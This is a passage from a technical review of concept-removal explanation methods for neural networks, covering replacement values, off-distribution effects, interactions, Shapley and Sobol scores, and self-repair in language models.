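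The heatmap can leave out much of what explains the prediction, though, because a ReLU sets negative values to zero. Eriksson and colleagues left out the ReLU, and in every photograph they showed for this comparison, the ordinary Grad-CAM map had more negative area than positive. In the wolf example, a ReLU would change the ears' value from −0.069 to zero, making them look irrelevant.

With absolute values, the ears would score 0.069 and the snow 0.023, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the ears helped wolf more than the snow did. Variance also hides the direction. If a concept is present half the time and removing it changes the output by 0.4, it gives the output a variance of 0.04 whether the change is up or down. Sobol indices, which divide the output's variance among concepts, therefore measure how much a concept matters but not whether it raises or lowers the output. That may be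 enough for choosing which concepts to examine, but it can't support a claim that a concept favoured the class. MACE keeps signed scores and uses the sign when pruning concepts.

### Concepts that are missing from the image

A removal score can detect negative evidence only from a concept that is present. If a red coat would count strongly against the class wolf, scoring a photograph of a grey wolf won't show this, because there is no red coat to remove.

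Hesse and colleagues define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if the concept's presence lowers its activation. Such a unit needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept and positive input from something else. To look for these units in three image networks, they found the image patches that activated each unit least and pasted them into a corner of the 100 images that activated the unit most.

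| Network | Original activation | Random patch added | Least activating patch added |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The random patches show how much of the fall comes from pasting in any patch. This effect accounts for little of the fall in VGG19 and ResNet-50, but for 0.04 of the 0.10 fall in the vision transformer. These figures are for single units, so they don't show how much the class probabilities depend on absences.

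The practical remedy is to score a class on images of other classes. For example, to test whether a red coat counts against the class "wolf", one can remove the red coat from photographs of foxes and record the wolf logit.

Hesse and colleagues used a gradient version of this idea to correct a skin lesion classifier. In its training images, every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. The usual correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". Hesse and colleagues also penalised it for using the patch as evidence against "malignant".

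| Training | Average accuracy, no patches | Malignant accuracy, no patch | Malignant accuracy, patch added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Both penalties | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

With both penalties, the average accuracy on images without patches matched that of a network trained on unbiased data, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that they removed the bias. But the last column suggests that much of it survived, since adding a patch to malignant lesions still cut accuracy from 0.88 to 0.43.

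Some learned concepts behave somewhat like negation. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, found "Elsewhere" concepts among the most important for many classes. An Elsewhere concept for rabbits is active away from the rabbit, but only in images that contain one. A person who looked only at where it was active might name it "background" and wrongly conclude that the background was evidence for "rabbit".

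Absent concepts are also awkward to show to a reader. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) describes a system whose explanations are logical rules, which can include the absence of a concept. To show an absent concept, the system finds a similar image that contains it and highlights the concept there.

### Averaging over many images

Suppose snow scores +0.4 for wolf in one photograph, where the main rival is coyote, and −0.4 in another, where the main rival is arctic fox. The average is zero, the same as for a concept the classifier ignores. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4, which distinguishes snow from an ignored concept but not from one that always helps wolf.

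A global report should instead give the share of images with positive, negative and near-zero scores, and the average size of the positive and negative scores. For snow, this would be "positive in half the images, averaging +0.4, and negative in half, averaging −0.4". Splitting the images by main rival would show why the sign changes.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, report frequencies rather than averages. For each image, they find the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction, and the smallest sets that preserve it when all other concepts are removed. They count how often each set occurs across up to 700 images on which the model behaves the same way. To test whether the results generalise, they split the images randomly in half and compare the most frequent sets in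 each half. The same test would work for signed removal scores.

However, the plus and minus signs in their explanations mean something different. One explanation for "ship" combines "bay (+)" with "countryside (−)". The minus means that the image's activations point away from the countryside direction, not that countryside lowered the probability of ship. They also assume in their algorithms that restoring a concept never turns the model away from its original prediction. They give some evidence for this, but the assumption excludes any concept that counts against the predicted class strongly enough to overturn the decision.

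## What to put in the place of a removed concept

The choice of replacement value can change a removal score tenfold. In the wolf photograph, the grey coat scored 0.750 when its strength was set to zero. If half the photographs in the dataset show a full grey coat (strength 1) and half show none, the average strength is 0.5. Setting the coat's strength to this average gives logits of 3.5 for wolf, 3.5 for fox and 0.5 for dog, and the score drops to 0.379.

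| Replacement for the grey coat | Wolf probability left | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.117 | 0.750 |
| Average strength (0.5) | 0.488 | 0.379 |
| Strengths from all photographs, outputs averaged | 0.492 | 0.375 |
| Strengths from photographs with similar ears and snow, outputs averaged | 0.792 | 0.075 |

The last row assumes that nine in ten photographs with pointed ears and snow also show a grey coat. All four scores are correct, but they measure different things.

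| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | How does the output change with this component switched off? |
| Dataset average | How much does it matter that the concept is stronger or weaker here than usual? |
| Value from another input | What would the output be if the concept were as strong as it is in that input? |
| Blurring or generated infill | What would the output be if this region had no detail, or showed something that suits its surroundings? |
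| Average over plausible values | What output should we expect if we don't know the concept's strength? |
| Projecting out a direction | What would the output be if the activations had no component along the concept's direction? |
| Rewritten input | What would the output be for a similar photograph or text without the concept? |
| Retraining without the feature | How well can a model do the task if it never sees the feature? |

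### Zero, averages and borrowed values

Zero is a natural choice when a coefficient of zero means the concept is absent, as it does for the coat. It is less natural for a unit whose activation is usually around 5, because the rest of the network may never have received a zero from that unit.

The average depends on the dataset. If every photograph shows a grey wolf, the average coat strength is 1, and replacing the coat's strength with the average changes nothing, so the coat scores zero even though the prediction depends on it. An average may also be a value that never occurs, such as a coat strength of 0.5.

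Values borrowed from other inputs are ones the model does produce, but a single one can be misleading. In the wolf example, one borrowed strength gives the coat a score of either 0 or 0.750, so researchers usually average over many. They can also choose the other input carefully. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes a much-studied test in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For each sentence, researchers record the activations for a copy with different names and use those as the replacements. The two sentences are nearly identical apart from the names, so the borrowed activations fit well with the model's other activations. But researchers have to invent suitable pairs for every task, and for some tasks there may not be any.

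Blurring is an easy way to remove detail from an image, but Covert and colleagues point out that a large object such as a mountain survives it. Generated infill can put the removed concept back. If a researcher cuts out the wolf's coat and asks a generative model to fill the gap, the model may paint another grey coat, because that is what usually goes with the rest of the picture. The score would then be close to zero.

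### The dispute over plausible values

There are two ways to average over plausible values. Conditional removal uses values that occur together with the rest of the input, as in the last row of the wolf table. Interventional removal uses values from the whole dataset, whatever the rest of the input looks like.

Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal with an argument from probability. They treat a classifier's output as an estimate of how probable each label is, given the input. When some features are withheld, the output should be the probability of each label given the features that remain. If $x_S$ stands for the features kept and $X_{\bar S}$ for those withheld, the rules of probability allow only one formula for this:

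$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Other replacements can satisfy the same rules, but only for data unlike the real data. Setting features to zero is right if they are always zero. Interventional removal is right if the features are independent. Using the average value also assumes that the model is linear. Softmax isn't linear, which is why the second and third rows of the wolf table differ slightly.

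Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditional removal confuses the world with the model. In the world, a person's income and postcode are related. But the model's inputs are just numbers that someone enters, and a researcher can change one without touching the other. The question is what the model does after such an intervention:

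$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

This formula is the previous one without the condition. The withheld features still vary together as they do in the data, but they no longer depend on the features kept.

Janzing and colleagues test the two approaches on a model that, like the earlier loan model with income and postcode, has two inputs that always agree and uses only one of them. Suppose each input is 1 (high) or 0 (low) equally often, and the model outputs the income. The scores below are for an applicant with a high income and a high postcode. The Shapley values come from Janzing and colleagues' example, and the removal scores follow from the same averages.

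| Score | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Income, removed alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Postcode, removed alone | 0 | 0 |
| Income, Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Postcode, Shapley value | 0.25 | 0 |

Under conditional removal, the Shapley value gives the unused postcode half the credit. The removal score makes the opposite error and gives income zero. When income is withheld, the postcode still implies that it must be high, so the expected output stays at 1. Interventional removal gives sensible answers on both measures.

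Interventional removal is the better choice for faithfulness, and Covert and colleagues recommend it for studying a model's mechanism. Conditional removal instead measures how much information a feature carries about the output, including through other features. Someone who wants to know whether loan decisions can be guessed from postcodes might well prefer conditional removal.

The dispute also affects SHAP, a widely used software package. Its designers proposed the conditional average but approximated it with the interventional one, which was easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional average is the right method, and that attempts to improve it by getting closer to the conditional average make it worse.

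A drawback of interventional removal is that it gives the loan model applicants with a high income and a low postcode, who never appeared in the training data. Networks that used only income, only postcode, or the average of the two would all have fitted that data perfectly. Their outputs differ only when one feature is high and the other is low, so the data can't have determined how the trained network treats such applicants.

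### When the altered input is strange

An input or internal state is off-distribution if it is unlike those that occurred in the model's training. If removing a concept lowers the model's output, the concept may have mattered, or the drop may have occurred because the removal made the input or state off-distribution.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the mean colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies of the network trained on images altered in the same way averaged 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed for the task.

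This shows that a collapse in accuracy is poor evidence that the removed pixels were essential. It doesn't prove that the strangeness of the altered images caused all of the difference between 0.5% and 63.53%, because the original network may have relied on details that were now missing, while the new copies learned to predict without them.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) examined what a network does when parts of an image are missing. They blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50. They also tested a vision transformer, ViT-S, which allowed them to leave patches out without replacing them.

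When half of each photograph was blacked out, ResNet-50 often predicted unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These labels are reasonable for a picture covered in black squares, but have little to do with what was underneath. The predictions were already largely unrelated to the photograph when a quarter of it was black. They also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

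The comparison changes the type of network as well as the method of removal. But when Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half the patches removed at random, its predictions became much more stable. This suggests that unfamiliar black patches were a large part of the problem.

The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, which scores regions of an image by switching them on and off, with eight different replacement colours. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME ranked highest under different colours agreed barely more than random selections would. The explanation therefore depended heavily on a more or less arbitrary choice of colour.

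Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual account of the problem is slightly wrong. For a particular trained model, they say, replacing some features certainly caused the fall in confidence. But people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, and on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting weights.

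They give the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To remove a word, a researcher replaces it with a special mask token that never appeared in the training data. Every word's score then depends on the model's output for the mask. If the model happens to give the mask a positive probability of 0.9, a word with a probability of 0.8 would score −0.1 and appear to count against "positive". If training from another random start led the model to give the mask 0.3, the same word would score +0.5, even if its own probability were still 0.8.

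### Training with features missing

One response is to train a model on inputs with features missing, so that they are no longer strange. Hooker and colleagues built a test of explanation methods on this idea and named it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the mean colour.
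3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a deliberately bad ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held up until the 12 uninformative features had been removed. On real photographs, three standard gradient-based methods did no better than ranking the pixels at random, though two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

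But ROAR tests a new network, not the one we wanted to explain. If we retrain the loan model without income, it will learn to use postcode and do just as well, so income will look unimportant. Covert and colleagues show that, in general, the best possible model trained without a feature gives the same output as conditional removal. Retraining therefore avoids strange inputs but has the same weakness as conditional removal. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is gone.

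*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; most recent version a 2026 workshop paper) describes another weakness. Blurring an importance map before ranking the pixels can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions. Many of these improvements were small.

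ROAR appears to favour maps that remove solid blocks. Removing a random half of the pixels from bird photographs left a retrained network with an accuracy of 0.71, while removing a random rectangle of the same area gave 0.28. Neither choice used any information about the network. A good ROAR score may therefore reflect the shape of the removed region more than the quality of the explanation.

Hase and colleagues change how the original model is trained so that they don't need a separate test network. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Because the trained model has seen incomplete texts, researchers can explain its individual predictions by removing words. Across six datasets, this training reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. They also compared five ways to remove words, including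 deleting them and hiding them from the model's attention. Some produced less strange inputs than others, but changing the training helped much more.

Training on incomplete texts is a good option for someone who is building a model. It doesn't help explain a finished model, because retraining would produce a different one. It also doesn't train the model on altered activations, so removing concepts inside the network may still create strange internal states.

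### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose a solution that leaves the model unchanged. They separate two effects of replacing a component's value. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing happens when the replacement inserts false information, so the model treats the input as a different one or ends up in an incoherent state. A measure of a component's importance should include the effect of deletion and as little of the effect of spoofing as possible.

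Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x \text{ with the component set to } a),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered predictions are from the originals. $a^*$ has no direct formula, so Li and Janson start from the component's average and improve it step by step with gradients.

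The argument for using the least damaging constant is that zero, the average and a value borrowed at random all delete all the information the component carried about the current input. If one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing, where the replacement gives the rest of the model false information about the input. A randomly chosen replacement also can't do less damage on average than the best constant, because an average of several losses is never below the smallest of them.

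Li and Janson tested this on the sentences about Mary and John with GPT-2-small, an early language model. They measured the damage from replacing each attention head and each of the other main processing blocks, then compared the resulting rankings with those from using the matched sentences with different names. They consider this the best earlier method where suitable pairs exist.

| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with matched sentences |
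|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from setting it to zero was due to the replacement. When the component was replaced with the average instead, the figure was still about two-thirds. The correlations are weaker evidence, because the matched sentences are another method, not a known right answer. Still, they suggest that the choice of replacement affects which components look important, as well as how important they look.

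Li and Janson accept that optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing, since every possible constant may give the model some information. The best constant also depends on the dataset, as the average does. If every photograph shows a grey wolf, the best constant is a full grey coat, and the coat again appears not to matter. Because the method measures damage to the predictions, it doesn't show whether a component counted for or against a class. A researcher who needs the sign can use $a^*$ as the replacement value in an ordinary removal score.

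*MIB* (2025), a standard benchmark for comparing ways to find the parts of a language model responsible for a task, includes optimal ablation as one of its replacements. Its version also starts from the average and takes up to 1,000 steps, but it chooses the constant that best helps the model predict the correct text, whereas Li and Janson choose the one that best preserves the model's original predictions. The two constants may differ if the original model makes many mistakes.

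### Erasing a direction

Projecting out a concept's direction, with the formula from Li and colleagues, is only as reliable as the direction itself.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, one for stripes and one for grass. In the labelled photographs, every striped animal stands on grass, giving $(1, 1)$, and every unstriped animal stands on bare ground, giving $(0, 0)$. A linear classifier trained to detect stripes can use either coordinate, and a common kind of classifier will use both equally, so its direction is $(1, 1)$. Now take a zebra on a road, $(1, 0)$. Projecting out the direction gives

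$$(1, 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1) = (0.5, -0.5)$$

The projection leaves half the stripes in place and subtracts half a unit of grass from a photograph that had none. For a zebra on grass, it removes both concepts completely, so the score for "stripes" includes the whole effect of the grass.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier trained to detect a concept is likely to use other features too, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Methods that rely on such a classifier can fail to remove the concept and, in the worst case, destroy all the features the model needs for its main task.

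LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a stronger guarantee. After it has been applied, no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations any better than by always giving the same answer. Among all linear adjustments that achieve this, it changes the activations least on average. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula is

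$$a' = a - \frac{w \cdot (a - \mu)}{w \cdot c}\, c, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} c$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, and $c$ records how strongly each activation varies with the concept's label. The formula assumes that $\Sigma$ can be inverted.

Suppose half the animals have stripes, and 80% of striped animals but only 20% of unstriped ones stand on grass. LEACE changes a zebra on grass from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.5, 0.7)$. It sets stripes to their average, as we want, but also removes 0.3 units of grass, because grass helps to predict stripes. If the classifier uses grass, the score for stripes will include some of the effect of grass.

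Removing a concept raises the dispute over plausible values again. LEACE aims to remove information about a concept, including what correlated concepts reveal about it. That helps prevent a model from using gender, for instance, which it could otherwise guess from related features. But LEACE removes too much for measuring how much the model used a concept itself, such as stripes.

LEACE can also remove too little. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when stripes are absent and either −1 or +1, equally often, when they are present. Its average is zero in both cases, so no linear classifier can detect stripes from it, and LEACE has nothing to remove. The next layer can easily detect them by responding to any value far from zero. A zero removal score after erasure therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the concept.

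### Rewriting the input

The remaining option is to change the photograph or text itself and run the whole network again. People can do this by hand, as they did for the restaurant reviews in the CEBaB benchmark. A well-edited input looks like an ordinary one, which avoids many of the problems above, but editing is expensive and may change more than the intended concept.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) automate the process in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. Their framework combines the classifier with a causal model of how the concepts affect one another and a generator that turns a list of concepts into an image. To test a concept, a researcher changes it in the causal model, updates any concepts it affects, generates a new image and runs the classifier on it. The result is a probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the concept would produce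 a given prediction when both were previously absent. They demonstrate this on classifiers of celebrity photographs.

Using a causal model makes explicit an assumption that other replacements leave hidden, which is what else changes when the concept changes. If a researcher changes a face from young to old and the model has an arrow from age to hair colour, the new face may also have grey hair, and the effect of that hair on the classifier counts towards age. Without the arrow, the hair stays the same and age is scored on its own.

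## Redundant and interacting concepts

Removing one concept at a time can mislead even with a well-chosen replacement value, because the other concepts stay in place. They may produce the same output without the removed concept, or they may have no effect without it.

Two invented models show both problems. Each detects concepts A and B, such as a zebra's stripes and mane, and outputs the probability of "zebra". The "either" model gives a high probability when at least one concept is present, while the "both" model does so only when the two are present together.

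| Concepts present | Either model | Both model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When a photograph contains both A and B, removing just one of them doesn't change the output of the "either" model, so each concept has a removal score of 0. Removing both gives a score of 0.90. Someone who saw only the individual scores would conclude that the model recognises zebras by something other than stripes or manes.

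In the both model, removing either concept lowers the prediction by 0.90, so each concept correctly scores 0.90. Removing both concepts also lowers the prediction by 0.90, but the two scores add up to 1.80, so they can't be shares of the prediction.

The wolf example has a milder version of the same problem. The scores for the ears, coat and snow add up to 0.703, but removing all three lowers the wolf probability by only 0.533, to one third, because every logit is then zero. The coat's score of 0.750 is larger than both figures.

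### When the scores add up

In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) work out when the scores from removing concepts one at a time add up to the prediction. They consider concepts that a decoder can turn back into activations, as in factorisation or a sparse autoencoder. If the decoder and the head together compute a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant, the scores and a baseline add up exactly to the output for the reconstructed activations. Otherwise the sum can differ from that output, and the possible error grows with the head's curvature and the strength of the concepts. The sum can also differ from the original model's output because the reconstruction is imperfect.

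The wolf scores are off in this way because softmax is nonlinear. Softmax can also make two concepts look redundant when the model is just very confident, but their log-odds scores still show how much evidence each one supplies.

Changing the scale doesn't help with the "either" model. Its log-odds are 2.94 whether one concept is present or both, so each concept scores zero on every scale. The redundancy in this model comes from how it combines the concepts.

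### Shapley values

The Shapley value, a concept's average effect over all orders of adding the concepts, always produces scores with the right total. With two concepts there are only two orders. If $v$ is the model's output with the listed concepts present, the value for A is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A, B) - v(B)\big]$$

In the either model, A adds 0.90 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. In the both model, A adds nothing when it comes first and 0.90 when it comes second, which also gives 0.45. B gets 0.45 in each model too. The values correctly sum to 0.90, but they don't distinguish the two models. Someone who wants to change the prediction needs that distinction, because removing one concept is enough in the both model but has no effect in the either model.

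For the wolf photograph, the Shapley values are −0.151 for the ears, 0.635 for the coat and 0.049 for the snow, which add up to 0.533. The ears' Shapley value is about twice their removal score of −0.069. Removal tests the ears only alongside the coat, which favours wolf so strongly that the ears have little effect. On their own, the ears lower the wolf probability from 0.333 to 0.114.

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adapts Shapley values to learned concepts in a method called ConceptSHAP. The paper first defines completeness as how well the model's predictions can be recovered from a set of concepts. ConceptSHAP then scores each concept by how much it adds to completeness across different sets. A concept's score therefore depends on which other concepts are in the list, so adding a near-duplicate of "stripes" will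 usually lower the score of the original.

The main drawback of exact Shapley values is the amount of computation. Calculating them requires the output for all $2^m$ combinations of $m$ concepts. Ten concepts require 1,024 runs of the head, which is easy. The 64 active features of the sparse autoencoder described earlier would require about 18 billion billion runs, so researchers have to sample some of the orders and estimate the values.

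### Sobol indices and CRAFT

Total Sobol indices also take interactions into account. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use them to rank concepts that they find by factorising the activations of image crops. They multiply each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, run the head, and repeat with new random numbers. The index for concept $i$ is

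$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid \text{all multipliers except } i)\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The numerator holds the other concepts fixed, measures how much the output varies as concept $i$ changes, and averages the result over many settings of the others. An interaction of any order therefore counts towards the index.

Suppose each concept in the invented models is on or off with equal chances. In the either model, switching A changes the output by 0.90 when B is off and does nothing when B is on. The average variance due to A is 0.101 and the total variance is 0.152, so the index is two thirds. The index is also two thirds in the both model, because A matters there only when B is on.

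The indices for A and B add up to 4/3. They would add up to 1 if the concepts' effects on the output were additive, so the excess reveals an interaction, but it doesn't show whether the concepts can replace each other or need each other. Like other measures of variance, the index has no sign.

CRAFT compares its Sobol ranking of concepts with the ranking from TCAV, the usual gradient-based test with concept activation vectors. One test removes concepts in order of importance and tracks how fast the class logit falls, and the other adds them in order and tracks how fast it rises. On more than 100,000 images, the logit changed faster with the Sobol ranking in both tests, and the result also held for concepts from other kinds of factorisation.

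This is good evidence that the Sobol ranking is better than a gradient ranking at finding concepts whose removal matters. In the either model, for instance, the gradient is zero because the output is saturated. But Fel and colleagues judged the rankings by removing and adding concepts, which is close to how they calculated the indices. They also didn't compare the indices with single removal scores, so the test doesn't show how much accounting for interactions improved the ranking.

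### Removing pairs and groups

To find out whether two concepts are redundant, a researcher can remove both. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a standard formula for the part of the joint effect that the single effects don't account for:

$$I_{A,B} = R_{A,B} - R_A - R_B$$

Here $R_{A,B}$ is the score for removing A and B together. The interaction is 0.90 − 0 − 0 = +0.90 in the either model and 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 = −0.90 in the both model. A positive value means the concepts can substitute for each other, and a negative value means the two single-removal scores include some of the same loss.

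In the wolf photograph, the ears and coat have an interaction of −0.236. Removing the coat lowers the wolf score by 0.750 when the ears are present and by 0.514 when they're not, because part of the coat's effect is to offset the ears' support for fox. So a negative interaction doesn't always mean two concepts support the same class.

Checking every pair among 64 features takes 2,016 more runs, and every triple takes another 41,664. Checking pairs can still miss redundancy, because if any one of three concepts is enough to produce the output, removing any two changes nothing. Removing larger groups also makes the altered input more unusual, which can distort the joint score.

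Gong and colleagues avoid trying every combination by starting from a set of components that someone already suspects. They score every other component with the set present and again with the set removed, then rank the components by how much their effect grows. The method takes about two runs per component. They prove that the change in a component's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the set, including the high-order ones.

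They also prove that testing components one by one in the intact model can't do this, because a backup that never acts while the main component works can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect as a component that does nothing.

### Sufficiency beside necessity

A removal score tests whether a concept is necessary, given everything else in the input. The opposite test, which Kůr and colleagues call insertion, removes everything, puts one concept back, and records how far the output rises. A's insertion score is 0.90 in the "either" model and 0 in the "both" model. Together, the removal and insertion scores identify the model.

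| Score for A | Either model | Both model | Runs of the head for $m$ concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 0.90 | $m + 1$ |
| Insertion | 0.90 | 0 | $m + 1$ |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 | $2^m$ for an exact value |
| Total Sobol index | 0.67 | 0.67 | Many random settings |
| Interaction with B | +0.90 | −0.90 | $m + 1$, plus one for each pair |

Insertion takes little compute and detects simple redundancy that removal misses. However, an input containing only one concept may be even stranger than an input with one concept missing.

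Canizales and colleagues apply the same two tests to groups of concepts, searching for the smallest set that passes each. In the either model, the smallest set whose removal changes the prediction is A and B together, while A alone or B alone is enough to preserve it. In the both model, removing A alone or B alone changes the prediction, and preserving it takes both.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, look for a smallest set of pixels that is sufficient, meaning that the classifier still gives the same label when they mask everything else. They also look for "complete" sets, which are both sufficient and necessary, so the label changes when they mask the set itself. Their program takes an average of six seconds per image on a ResNet-50.

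The results show that pixels can be sufficient for a label yet support it only weakly. For a photograph that the network labelled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, the sufficient pixels preserved the label with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger, complete set raised the confidence to 0.757, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". Returning to the original 0.6 required restoring 82% of the image. The pixels added at this stage lowered the confidence, although the network labelled them "washbasin" when given them alone.

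Restoring evidence can change the label. In a photograph of a ladybird, one small set of pixels was sufficient for the label "ladybug", but restoring at most 20 more changed the label to "adolescent newt". With the full photograph, the label was "ladybug" again. The algorithms of Canizales and colleagues rely on the assumption that restoring evidence never overturns the original prediction. That assumption can fail for pixels, and although it may hold better for whole concepts, a researcher can't be sure that it does.

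### Self-repair in language models

When a researcher removes one part of a language model, later parts often compensate for some of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important part look unimportant.

The layers of these models add their outputs to a running total, which the model turns into a logit for each possible next token. A part's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to a token's logit. A removal score measures the part's total effect, which is the change in the logit when a researcher removes the part and lets the later parts recompute their outputs.

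In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the total and direct effects of removing each layer of a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and removed a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the removal also deprives later layers of information.

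The difference came from two responses in later layers. Removing one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than usual. It also made some late MLP layers, which process each token separately, lower the logit of the most likely token less than before. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the removed layer explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

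One early suspected cause of self-repair was dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so might make it better at working with parts missing. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so something else must have caused its self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text and after removing smaller parts of a model. They removed single attention heads, which are components of an attention layer and unrelated to a classifier's head, from models in several families. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of its training data. If an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

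Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the correct token's logit rose after the head was removed. A head that helped would then get a negative removal score on that token. Averages hide this variation, so a single correction, such as multiplying every score by three, won't recover the true direct effects.

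Part of the self-repair came from the model rescaling the running total according to its size before producing logits. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. For one head in Pythia-160M, this amplification occurred on 91% of the tokens they examined when they replaced the head's output with a value from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. The choice of replacement value therefore also affects the amount of self-repair.

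Another part came from erasure, in which a later component partly cancels an earlier one. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases, but the neurons responsible changed with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked among the ten most important in more than 16% of cases.

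Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought it was too noisy to have one. On their account, the later parts that seem to compensate for a removed component were already counteracting it before the removal, and they counteract it less when its signal weakens, so nothing new switches on.

To test this, they asked four language models whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed the signal of these neurons gradually, from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component contributed:

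$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for the halfway point and −1 for the opposite signal. A negative $\gamma$ marks a component that opposes the signal. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Straight lines fitted to three signal levels predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, whereas a component that stayed inactive until the signal disappeared would have produced a bend.

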